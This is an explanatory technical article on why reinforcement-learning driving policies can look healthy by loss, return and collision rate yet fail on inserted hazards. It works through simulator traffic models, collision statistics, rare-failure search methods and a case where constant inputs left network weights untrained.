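# Why a driving policy with good training metrics can still fail, and how inserted hazards reveal it

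## How a driving policy is trained and which numbers are logged

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what a vehicle observes into an action, such as braking, or a planned path for the next few seconds. Developers often train policies in simulation because learning by trial and error involves too many crashes to allow on public roads. During training, software logs the policy's loss, the reward it collects, and how often it collides. Developers use these training metrics to judge whether the policy is improving and when to stop training. A policy can do well on all of them without learning to react to an obstacle in its lane, because of how the training works and what the simulator puts on the road.

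### Rewards, returns and PPO

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. In the terms of OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, a policy receives an observation at each time step, a partial description of the state of the world, and outputs an action. The simulator then advances one step and issues a reward, a number for how good or bad the new situation is. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training aims only to find the policy with the highest expected return. If a developer wants the car to keep its distance, the reward has to reflect that, and the episodes have to include situations in which keeping a distance increases the return.

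Most algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below 1 for every step between it and the present. With the common factor of 0.99, a reward 79 steps away counts for about 45 percent as much as an immediate one. OpenAI notes that in practice, people often aim to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards and use the discount only in the algorithm's estimates.

A popular algorithm for training driving policies is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. After a stretch of driving, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. A second network, the value network, provides the expectation by predicting the return from the current observation onwards. The "advantage" of each step is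 roughly the return that followed minus the predicted return. A clip limits the incentive to change the policy too far. If the policy braked with probability 0.30 in some situation and the advantage was positive, then at the usual clip setting of 0.2 the objective stops increasing once that probability passes 0.36. In the original tests on seven simulated robot tasks, PPO with this setting averaged a normalised score of 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, below that of a random policy.

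The training method has changed little since. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses PPO with a clip of 0.2 and a discount of 0.99 over 1.5 billion simulated steps. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) scales PPO to 300 million samples in one driving simulator and 500 million in another. At any scale, PPO compares actions that the policy tried in situations that arose during training, and it does not represent obstacles separately.

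### Why the losses are a poor guide

In ordinary machine learning, a loss measures error on a fixed body of data, and a falling loss on fresh data means a better model. The policy loss in reinforcement learning does not track performance in this way. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, gives two reasons, using the simplest algorithm in PPO's family. First, the data come from the policy itself, so each update changes the data used to compute the next loss. Second, the loss does not approximate the return, even on average. Its slope points in a useful direction when the update begins, but after the first step the loss is no longer connected to performance. The chapter states that "The loss function means nothing" and advises watching average return instead.

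The value loss is the squared difference between the return that the value network predicted and an estimate of the return that followed. A low value loss means only that the network predicts the current policy's returns well. The loss can be low even for a policy that hits every parked car, if it hits them all in the same way.

A value network can match its training target closely and still predict the true value poorly, because the target includes the network's own earlier estimates. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on simulated walking tasks and compared the value network with the true value, estimated from a very large number of extra samples. On a two-legged walker, the network missed the true value by about 50 percent despite closely matching its target. In the same study, updates later in training that raised PPO's objective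 often lowered the true reward. The value network is still useful, since agents trained without one ended up with almost ten times less reward. The 50 percent error was measured on a simulated walker and may not hold for a car, but driving policies that use PPO fit their value networks in the same way.

### What the other vehicles do

Return and collision rate are better candidates because both describe what happened on the simulated road, but how useful they are depends on the simulator. Waymax, from Waymo and Google DeepMind (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), builds its scenes from real recordings of about nine seconds each. It uses the first second to set up the scene and then simulates 80 steps of 0.1 s. It represents vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as boxes with a position, a heading and a speed, and produces no camera or lidar data. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*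 (2026) groups Waymax with PufferDrive and Gigaflow as simulators that leave out images to run fast enough for large-scale training. A policy in such a simulator never has to recognise a parked car in an image, so if it fails to brake, the cause is not an error in image recognition.

One way to simulate the other vehicles is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle (the one the policy controls) does. This is realistic as long as the ego vehicle does what the human driver did. If it slows or turns elsewhere, the replayed cars don't react, and a clip on Waymo's *Waymax* project page shows them driving straight through a stopped vehicle. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReactSim-Bench*. They took 2,636 recorded scenes, changed the ego vehicle's path or speed, and replayed everyone else's motion. The ego vehicle was in at least one collision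 in 83.46 percent of the scenes. They had chosen scenes that would force a reaction, so the figure would be lower for ordinary driving.

The alternative is reactive traffic, which responds to the ego vehicle. The standard version uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a vehicle's acceleration from the distance and relative speed of whatever is directly ahead of it. In Waymax, an IDM vehicle keeps to its recorded path and adjusts only its speed. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that IDM accounts only for the vehicle in front, and so responds late in complicated scenes. In the paper's simulations, the rate of collisions involving the ego vehicle was 2.33 percent with IDM traffic and 1.45 percent with traffic controlled by a neural network. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that the nuPlan simulator leaves pedestrians and cyclists non-reactive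 because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

The choice of traffic affects both what a policy learns and how good it looks. Fu and colleagues trained policies with another reinforcement-learning algorithm, some against log replay and some against IDM traffic, and then tested each against both:

| Traffic in training | Collision rate, tested on log replay | Collision rate, tested on IDM traffic |
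|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| IDM | 25.15% | 6.50% |

They attribute this to IDM vehicles stopping for the ego vehicle, which reduces the policy's incentive to learn to avoid them. A developer who trained and tested on IDM traffic would have logged 6.50 percent and would not have seen the 25 percent figure. The difference is not always so large. The planner of Jaeger and colleagues scored 91.3 out of 100 with log replay and 90.6 with reactive traffic.

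### Open loop and closed loop

Evaluators also choose whether the policy controls the car. In open-loop scoring, the policy proposes a plan at each recorded moment, the evaluator compares the plan with what the human driver did or checks it against safety rules, and the recording continues unchanged. In a closed-loop run, the policy's actions take effect, and it plans its next action from the situation they produce. Open-loop scoring always uses recorded traffic, while a closed-loop run can use either log replay or reactive traffic.

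Open-loop and closed-loop scores can disagree badly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes much of this to the situations being tested. Open-loop tests use situations that a human driver got into, while closed-loop tests use those that the policy gets itself into. Open-loop scores also tend to penalise a sensible plan for differing from the human's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same planners on both kinds of test. Across seven planners, distance from the human's path had no significant relation to closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings). A newer open-loop score that checks for collisions, progress and staying on the road did much better, at 0.90 across eight planners, though its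 collision component alone reached only 0.45. Both samples are small. Wang and colleagues also recount an earlier result in which a simple network that received only the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, with no information about other traffic, matched the best open-loop results of its day on a standard dataset.

So a careful developer would train and test in closed loop, with traffic that reacts. Parham Sharaf did both.

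### A cruise controller in Waymax

*Multi-Agent RL for Autonomous Driving in Waymax* (Sharaf, 2025) describes a small policy for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and slows behind other vehicles. The paper is a self-published account of a project run on a laptop, and it is useful because it documents in detail what went wrong. Despite the title, only one vehicle learns; the rest follow IDM. Sharaf first used log replay but gave it up because replayed cars kept hitting the ego vehicle from behind whenever it slowed.

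An episode lasts 80 steps of 0.1 s, and the ego vehicle starts at its recorded speed of 20.2 m/s, about 73 km/h. The target speed is 10 m/s. In the final version, every training episode also puts a stationary or slow vehicle in the ego vehicle's path, 55 to 80 m ahead. The policy receives seven numbers:

| Input | How Sharaf computes it | Value at the start, clear road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | speed ÷ 10 | 2.02 |
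| Speed error | (speed − 10) ÷ 10 | 1.02 |
| Heading, cosine | cosine of the heading angle | depends on the road |
| Heading, sine | sine of the heading angle | depends on the road |
| Progress | fraction of the episode elapsed | 0 |
| Gap | distance to the lead vehicle ÷ 80, capped at 1 | 1 |
| Closing speed | (own speed − lead vehicle's speed) ÷ 10 | 0 |

The lead vehicle is the nearest one ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. Only the last two inputs contain information about other traffic. The second is redundant because it always equals the first minus 1. The policy picks one of three accelerations, −4, 0 or +2 m/s², and does not steer. At full braking, the ego vehicle needs 51 m to stop from its starting speed.

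The reward at each step depends on how close the ego vehicle's speed v is to a safe speed:

reward = 20 · (1 − tanh(|v_safe − v| / 4)), minus 50 if the vehicle is off the road

v_safe = min(10, √(2 · 3 · max(gap − 7.5, 0)))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the reward is 20 at exactly the safe speed and falls towards 0 as the vehicle's speed moves further from it. A collision subtracts 200 points and ends the episode. The square root is the textbook stopping-distance formula, rearranged to give the highest speed from which a car braking steadily at 3 m/s² can still stop 7.5 m short of the lead vehicle. Sharaf calls this a braking envelope. At a gap of 80 m the root is 20.9 m/s, so the cap applies and v_safe is 10 m/s. At 20 m it is √75, or 8.7 m/s, and at 9 m it is √9, or 3 m/s. The root drops below the cap at a gap of about 24 m, and from there the vehicle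 has to slow down as the gap closes to keep receiving the full reward. At a gap of 9 m, a vehicle travelling at 3 m/s receives all 20 points for that step, and one travelling at 9 m/s receives 1.9.

This reward is sensible on paper, but its sum over an episode is hard to interpret because it depends on what was on the road as well as on how well the policy drove. On a clear road, a policy that brakes to 10 m/s and stays there can collect roughly 1,200 points without using the gap or the closing speed. Sharaf's final policy, which met an obstacle in every episode and had learned to brake for it, averaged 941 over its last ten training episodes.

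Sharaf needed fourteen training runs to reach that result and diagnosed ten distinct failures along the way, some under earlier versions of the reward. The losses looked healthy in all ten. In three, the return also looked excellent and the policy rarely collided in training, but it drove into a parked car that Sharaf put in its path. All three policies had trained in closed loop with reactive traffic, so neither open-loop scoring nor replayed cars can explain these failures. Someone following OpenAI's advice to ignore the loss and watch the average return would have missed all three.

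## What a collision count measures

The collision counts of the three policies that drove into Sharaf's parked car were correct. The mistake was to infer from a low count that a policy avoids obstacles. That inference holds only if the policy met obstacles it would have hit had it not reacted, and if those obstacles resemble the ones it will meet later. A training log normally doesn't record whether either condition was met.

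### Encounters and reactions

An encounter is a situation in which the ego vehicle will collide unless it reacts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, use a list of five kinds of conflict between road users that can serve as encounter types: two paths merge, two paths cross, something blocks the path, or two vehicles approach head-on, either on an open road or on one too narrow for both. If each episode contains at most one encounter, the probability of a collision in an episode is a sum over the types:

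P(collision) = Σ P(encounter of type k) × P(collision given an encounter of type k)

A collision count combines how often hazards appear with how often the policy fails to avoid them, so it can't show on its own how well the policy reacts. A policy that never brakes for stopped cars collides in 0.1 percent of training episodes if one episode in 1,000 contains a stopped car. A policy that brakes in time 19 times out of 20 has the same collision rate if one episode in 50 contains a stopped car.

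The policy also influences the first factor, because its driving determines which situations it gets into. Two versions of Sharaf's policy avoided encounters without learning to handle them. One accelerated to 25 m/s and outran all the traffic. A later version slowed to about 9 m/s, too slow to reach an obstacle more than about 90 m away before the eight-second episode ended.

Slow driving can also create encounters. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a single network that drives aggressively, normally or cautiously, depending on the reward weights it receives as input. In busy scenes with IDM traffic, the aggressive setting collided most, but the cautious setting collided slightly more often than the normal one. They attribute the cautious setting's extra collisions to hesitation in dense traffic, which can provoke dangerous situations.

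The second factor depends partly on the other drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* trained policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the moving vehicles. Each copy had a random weight between 0 and 1 for the collision penalty. At least one of the vehicles had a weight below 0.1 in 49 percent of collisions, compared with about 19 percent expected for randomly chosen pairs. If one vehicle had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference. A policy that trains among careful drivers will therefore have few collisions partly because those drivers are careful.

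### When later encounters differ from those in training

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether a low collision rate carries over to other traffic. They trained policies with PPO in self-play for 100 billion steps, counted over all vehicles, and saved versions during training. They ran each version in 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings and counted the collisions that the policy caused. A policy trained on a simple reward had a collision rate near zero at every saved version, including the earliest, when the traffic consisted of copies of itself. With IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times higher and did not improve steadily during training. A more elaborate reward produced the same pattern with a larger gap.

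More varied training can narrow this gap. Gigaflow, a larger self-play system, was trained with randomised reward weights, so its traffic contained many driving styles. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* cites more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents for Gigaflow in self-play, and a collision rate of 0.43 percent in Waymax with IDM traffic. The paper's own two policies, which also used randomised weights but were about a tenth of the size, collided in 2.20 and 4.32 percent of such episodes. The paper concludes that these two policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

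The mix of encounters can reverse the ranking of two driving policies. Distelzweig and colleagues compared their PPO policy with PDM, a rule-based planner that assumes other vehicles will hold their speed and picks the best of 15 candidate plans. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes with IDM traffic, PDM scored 63.7 out of 100 and the PPO policy scored 58.8. In the 1,000 busy scenes, PDM scored 24.0 and the PPO policy scored 46.7. The score also covers reaching the goal, staying on the road and comfort, so the reversal does not come from collisions alone.

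A policy can also face familiar situations with less accurate observations. *REINS* (2026) added random noise to two planners' observations on a simulated highway. With noise at 10 percent of each variable's normal spread, one planner's collision rate rose from 5.67 to 8.14 percent and the other's from 12.83 to 19.87 percent.

### What the simulator contributes to the count

While Sharaf's project still used log replay, the ego vehicle was in contact with another vehicle in 15 percent of time steps, and changing the collision penalty made no difference. Sharaf then checked which vehicle had hit which and found that replayed cars were hitting the ego vehicle from behind, which led to the switch to IDM traffic. Some of the replayed cars were travelling at 24 m/s and would have hit any policy that drove more slowly than the recorded traffic. Sharaf concluded that 15 percent was close to the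 best possible result.

After the switch, training collisions fell to zero, but the resulting policy drove straight through a stalled car. The IDM vehicles did not hit the ego vehicle from behind, and they drove faster than it did, so it had nothing ahead to hit. Neither the 15 percent nor the zero measured how the policy reacted to an obstacle in its lane.

Reactive traffic does not always lower the collision count. *REINS* tested two planners on highD, a set of recorded highway traffic, first with log replay and then with vehicles within 50 m switching to IDM once they began to interact with the ego vehicle. The collision rate rose from 6.12 to 6.94 percent for one planner and from 12.78 to 15.36 percent for the other. A developer therefore cannot assume that log replay always overstates the collision rate.

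Some collisions come from the recordings. When Fu and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own paths in Waymax, the simulator still registered a collision in 0.61 percent of episodes because of noise in the recorded positions and vehicle outlines. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* sorted 56 Waymax failures by cause, including cases of leaving the road. In 20 percent of the failures, another vehicle had appeared directly in front of or inside the ego vehicle. In 14 percent, a vehicle ahead or to the side braked and the policy hit it. The braking cases are much better evidence of how the policy reacts than the cases where a vehicle suddenly appeared, but a collision rate counts both equally.

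Evaluators can count only the collisions that the ego vehicle caused, as Distelzweig and colleagues do. This removes most hits from behind, but it can also remove those that happen because the policy braked hard for no reason.

Learned simulators can distort the count in the opposite direction. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop if the ego vehicle follows a given plan. Developers can train a policy inside one by rewarding it according to the predicted future. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AD-R1*, found that world models trained only on recordings of safe driving tend to predict safe outcomes for unsafe plans. For example, a pedestrian in the planned path may vanish from the prediction, or a lawn may turn into asphalt. Yan and colleagues call this "optimistic bias". A policy that never brakes could record few collisions while training in such a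 model, however many encounters it had.

A test of the bias uses 450 clips in which the ego vehicle follows an unsafe path for three seconds. One score is the overlap between the predicted and the correct occupied space around that path. Two models trained only on safe driving scored 14 and 21 percent. A third model, built by the team that made the test, also trained on artificial failures and scored 46 percent. The team made each failure by picking a target in a recorded scene, such as a wall or another car's expected position, and gradually bending the ego vehicle's path towards it. The test clips appear to come from the same procedure, which would favour the team's model.

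The effect on driving is stronger evidence because Yan and colleagues measured it on NavSim, a separate benchmark. Their starting policy scored 88.1, and further training inside a world model with the optimistic bias lowered the score to 85.3. Adding artificial failures to the world model's training data raised it to 89.1, and the complete method reached 89.8. According to the supplement to *AD-R1*, the policy's collision rate fell only from 1.8 to 1.6 percent. The driving score was 87.4 when half of the training samples were artificial, so adding more artificial failures did not always help.

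### Steps, episodes and vehicles

A collision rate also depends on its denominator. Fu and colleagues report the share of episodes with a collision at any time step, while Sharaf reports the share of steps with a collision, which was under 1 percent in the last 200 episodes of the final run. Sharaf describes episodes that ended in a collision as "nearly eliminated", but that step rate is consistent with a much larger share of episodes ending in a collision.

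The following calculation is the present author's, not Sharaf's. In the final version a collision ends the episode, so an episode that crashes at step c contributes c steps to the total, only one of them a collision. A clean episode contributes 80 steps and no collision. If a share q of episodes crash, the share of steps with a collision is

r = q / (c·q + 80·(1 − q))

which rearranges to

q = 80r / (1 + (80 − c)·r)

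If r is 1 percent and crashes happen at step 50, q is 0.8 / 1.3, or about 62 percent. In 200 episodes, 123 could have crashed, giving 123 collision steps out of 12,310. The value of q does not depend much on when the crash happens. At its starting speed, the ego vehicle covers 55 m in about 27 steps and 80 m in about 40, or more if it brakes.

| Step at which crashes occur | Share of episodes that crash, if 1% of steps are collisions | Share of steps that are collisions, if every episode crashes |
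|---|---|---|
| 30 | 53% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 57% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 62% | 2.0% |
| 60 | 67% | 1.7% |

A policy that crashed at step 50 of every episode would have collisions in only 2 percent of its steps. That rate would have to be below about 0.06 percent to show that fewer than 5 percent of episodes crashed at that point.

The return better supports Sharaf's description. On the same assumption about timing, an episode with a crash can earn at most about 420 points after the penalty, and a clean one about 1,200. The last ten episodes averaged 941, so at most three of them could have included a crash. Sharaf also notes that crashes appear as downward spikes in the plot of returns. "Nearly eliminated" may well be accurate, but a count of crashed episodes would have shown whether it was.

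The early 15 percent and the final 1 percent are also not comparable. In the early version a collision did not end the episode, so every step of contact counted. A single contact lasting 1.2 seconds takes up 12 of 80 steps, or 15 percent. Under the final rules the same contact would count as one step.

When a policy controls many vehicles, the developer has to choose whether to average the collision rate over scenes or over vehicles. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that averaging over scenes gives extra weight to scenes with few vehicles. If one vehicle collides in a scene with two vehicles and one collides in a scene with 50, the scene rates are 50 and 2 percent, which average to 26 percent. Pooling the vehicles gives 2 collisions out of 52, or about 4 percent.

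### What a run without collisions can establish

Suppose a policy completes n independent test episodes without a collision. If its true probability of colliding in an episode is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 200 clean episodes the bound is 1.5 percent, and after 10,000 it is 0.03 percent.

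The bound applies only to episodes drawn from the same distribution as the test, with the same mix of scenes, traffic model and fixed policy. Training episodes don't strictly qualify, because the policy changes after every update. The bound also covers the overall collision rate, not the rate at which the policy collides when it encounters a particular hazard. To bound that rate, n has to be the number of encounters. If 10,000 collision-free episodes included ten encounters with a stopped car, the record is compatible with a policy that hits a stopped car in 26 percent of encounters. If the episodes included no stopped cars, the record can't rule out a policy that always hits them.

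Even estimating the overall collision rate takes a great many episodes when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that judges the harm of one at-fault accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that its car is worth deploying. By the 3/n rule, 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million miles without an accident.

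### Finding rare failures with fewer episodes

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed that a tester can find failures much faster by choosing which starting conditions to test. In one simulated task, a policy drove a car around a racetrack with no other vehicles, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The starting condition was the shape of the track. In the other, a humanoid robot had to stay standing, and a fall counted as a failure. The starting condition was the robot's initial pose.

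The method needs a predictor that estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The finished policy fails too rarely for training one on its failures to be practical. The humanoid policy in the middle of the range that Uesato and colleagues studied failed once in 110,000 episodes, after training on about 300,000. They therefore used data from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker and failed more often, which required no extra episodes. Their network took the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions, and learned to predict whether the episode ended in failure.

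To look for a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random tracks, runs the policy on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the policy fails. For the humanoid, the tester draws 10,000 poses each time. The table gives the median over five policies for each task:

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | Reduction |
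|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Finding a driving failure took 2.7 hours with random testing and 1.1 minutes with the predictor. The predictor also took five minutes to train, so the method was 27 times faster overall.

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often worked better than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid policy. A policy can learn to handle the cases it failed on and still fail on others.

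Testing mostly on difficult tracks would overstate the failure rate, so the method corrects for this with importance weighting. If f(x) is the predicted probability of failure for starting condition x, the tester draws conditions at random, keeps each one with probability √f(x), and runs the policy on those it keeps. The estimated failure rate is

estimate = Z × average of (C / √f(x))

Here C is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f(x) over all starting conditions. Suppose the predictor gives easy tracks a failure probability of 0.0001 and hard tracks 0.01. The tester keeps 1 percent of the easy tracks and 10 percent of the hard ones. Hard tracks are then overrepresented tenfold relative to easy ones, so a failure on a hard track counts a tenth as much as a failure on an easy one. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still correct on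 average, provided the predictor never assigns zero to a condition that can cause a failure.

The weighted method needed 750 episodes to estimate the driving failure rate within a factor of three of its true value with 95 percent reliability, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the weighted method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000.

In the last experiment, Uesato and colleagues tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, taken from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed once, so counting failures could not distinguish between those 36. The weighted method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to pick. Reliability did not rise steadily over training, so choosing the last version would not have been safe either.

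The method assumes that the finished policy fails in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. It also searches only starting conditions that the test distribution can produce, so if no episode can contain a stopped car, a better search will not reveal that the policy ignores stopped cars. The 198-fold figure is evidence about finding rare failures, but the driving task had no traffic, so it is not evidence about how policies react to other vehicles.

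### Search in traffic, and whether the crashes count

More recent work searches for dangerous behaviour by other vehicles, often with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm varies the other vehicles' speeds and lane changes, keeps the scenarios that came closest to a collision, and varies those again. Chen and colleagues found that one such tool, AV-Fuzzer, kept producing mostly the same type of collision over 100 consecutive search steps, so the number of crashes rose with little increase in the number of different problems found.

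Their alternative first searches for scenarios with many conflicts, in which another vehicle and the ego vehicle reach the same place at nearly the same time. It then adjusts the timing to turn those conflicts into collisions. On Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, the method found up to 12 types of collision on straight roads, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer and 10 for another earlier tool. Without the restriction to straight roads, it found 14 types, compared with 11 for a third tool.

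A search that controls the other cars can force a crash that no driver could avoid. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) used one language model to place and steer two cars around the ego vehicle, and a stronger one to redirect the search when it stalled. The built-in autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, drove the ego vehicle and collided in about 91 percent of the resulting scenarios. They then classed a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the two seconds before it, the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop.

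| Search method | Avoidable collisions, ego vehicle at 60 mph | Avoidable collisions, ego vehicle at about 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 40% | 80% |
| ChatScene (language model without feedback) | 24% | 79% |
| PAFOT (genetic algorithm) | 31% | 31% |

At 60 mph, most collisions from all three methods were unavoidable by this test. The objection is therefore serious, and a 91 percent crash rate does not measure how badly the autopilot drives. At the lower speed, though, most crashes from each language-model method were avoidable, which suggests the autopilot could have done better. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the test weak evidence of a correctable fault. It checks only whether there was room or time to avoid the crash, not whether a particular manoeuvre would have succeeded.

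A crash can also be avoidable but so unlikely that it hardly matters. Uesato and colleagues could weight the failures they found by likelihood because they knew how often each starting condition occurred. When a search generates the behaviour of other cars, those frequencies are unknown, so the search can show that a policy fails in an encounter but not how often that encounter happens on the road.

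*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) generated tests from records of real failures and ran them on a policy based on IDM. The policy avoided head-on crashes when driving straight, but it often hit traffic cones in work zones and had side collisions when it moved sideways. In one test, it braked too early and kept changing speed even though the other vehicle was far enough away. If only collisions were measured, that test would have been counted as a success because the policy did not crash.

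## How an input can go unread through a whole training run

The policy that drove through Sharaf's stalled car received the information it needed to stop. Two of its seven inputs, the gap and the closing speed, describe the vehicle ahead, and both changed as the policy approached the stalled car. Neither had changed during training, so the policy had no chance to learn what a change meant.

### A run that looked like a success

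This is the seventh of the ten failures in *Multi-Agent RL for Autonomous Driving in Waymax*, and it followed the switch from log replay to IDM traffic. The IDM vehicles aimed for 15 m/s and the ego vehicle drove at 13.5 m/s, so the traffic always outran it. For the whole run, the gap input stayed at 1 and the closing-speed input at 0, the values for a clear road.

The ego vehicle starts faster than the traffic, at 20.2 m/s, but this makes little difference. By the present author's calculation, braking at 2 m/s² (the limit at the time) slows it to 15 m/s in 2.6 seconds, during which it gains only about 7 m on a car travelling at 15 m/s.

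Nothing was ahead of the car during training, so the policy could earn a high return and avoid every collision without using the gap or the closing speed. Sharaf describes the run as a success by every training metric. The fault appeared only when Sharaf added a parked car to the recorded scene, which took about 20 lines of code.

### What happens to the weights

According to Sharaf, the policy failed because the gap inputs carried no training signal. In my own derivation below, I work out what that means for individual weights.

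The policy network passes its seven inputs to a first layer of 64 units. Unit j multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wⱼᵢ, adds the results and a constant bias bⱼ, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum:

zⱼ = Σ wⱼᵢ · xᵢ + bⱼ

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ · xᵢ

∂L/∂bⱼ = δⱼ

Here δⱼ is the unit's error signal, ∂L/∂zⱼ, which measures how much the loss would change if zⱼ changed slightly.

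The closing-speed input was always 0, so the gradients of its 64 weights were 0 at every update, whatever the error signal, and the weights kept their random starting values. Sharaf used the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's steps by its past gradients but doesn't move a weight whose gradients have all been 0. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks weights, would have pulled these weights towards 0, but Sharaf's list of settings doesn't include it.

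The gap input was always 1, so its weight had the same gradient as the bias. Both moved by the same amount at every update, and the weight acted as a second bias. Training could adjust their sum to suit a clear road, but no episode contained any information about how to divide the sum between them. Consider two possible units, with the other inputs left out:

| | Gap weight | Bias | Sum on a clear road (gap input 1) | Sum with a car at half the sensing range (gap input 0.5) |
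|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Unit B | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.05 |

On a clear road the units are interchangeable, and more training on clear roads would not change that. When a car appears, the sum falls in unit A and rises by the same amount in unit B. The effect of closing speed is equally arbitrary, because each unit multiplies that input by a weight left over from before training. At 13.5 m/s towards a stalled car, the input goes from 0 to 1.35.

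The policy therefore does respond to its first stalled car, but the response is arbitrary. The later layers learned to hold a speed, and they now receive values unlike any they received in training. The probability of braking might rise, fall or barely change, depending on the random starting weights. A policy with this fault could brake for a parked car by luck, so passing a single test does not rule the fault out. Sharaf measured how earlier versions of the policy responded to the gap and found flat or inverted responses. This is consistent with the derivation, although some of those versions also had other faults.

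*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) describes a failure in image recognition that has the same basis. It studies networks that average the predictions of many weight settings, each of which fits the training data. In MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are 0 in every image. The weights on those pixels never affect a prediction, so training doesn't change their range of plausible values. If noise then makes the pixels non-zero in the test images, the averaged predictions become much worse than those of the single most probable setting, which ignores the pixels. Sharaf's network used only one weight setting, but it was trained without weight decay, so its unused weights also kept their random initial values.

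The paper extends the result to any linear dependence among the inputs. Sharaf's policy also has such a dependence, because its speed-error input is redundant with the speed. Training cannot determine how much the policy should rely on each, but this is harmless because the relation between them still holds after training. A gap that is constant during training does cause harm, since it changes as soon as a car stalls ahead.

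### When the input is missing

The gap and the closing speed were in the observation because of an earlier failure, the third on Sharaf's list. The policy then received only its own motion and the time elapsed. It learned to slow down, but it still hit traffic that braked ahead of it. The collision penalty could make such a policy more cautious on average, but could not teach it to brake for a particular car.

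Larger systems lack inputs as well. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on simulated traffic made of boxes and then connected it to a camera. They note that a policy trained on boxes misses brake lights and hand signals. More of the same training can't correct this, because the simulator represents neither.

### When another cue predicts the action

An input can also vary throughout training and still have little influence on the policy, because something else predicts the right action almost as well. Researchers call this causal confusion and have studied it mostly in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy recorded driving.

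de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can copy the recordings accurately by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the policy fails to brake for pedestrians. If the dashboard is hidden, the same network learns to respond to the pedestrian.

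The dashboard is a thought experiment, but "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested the idea in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the observation. Policies given this extra input predicted the expert's actions on unseen data with almost no error, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it or failed completely.

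de Haan and colleagues also cite driving results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted unseen driving better than one without them, but averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The spread was wide, at 5.7 and 2.6 respectively, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of this in the CARLA simulator. When a car is waiting at a red light, nearly every recorded frame shows it stationary and the driver not accelerating. Their policies learned to treat low speed as a reason not to accelerate, and some stopped and never set off again. The share of episodes that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, and most of the best results came from training on 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100.

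Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem. The aim was to make it rely less on the speed input. In an unfamiliar town with no traffic, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 percent. In dense traffic it rose from 13 to only 24 percent, and some cars still failed to set off.

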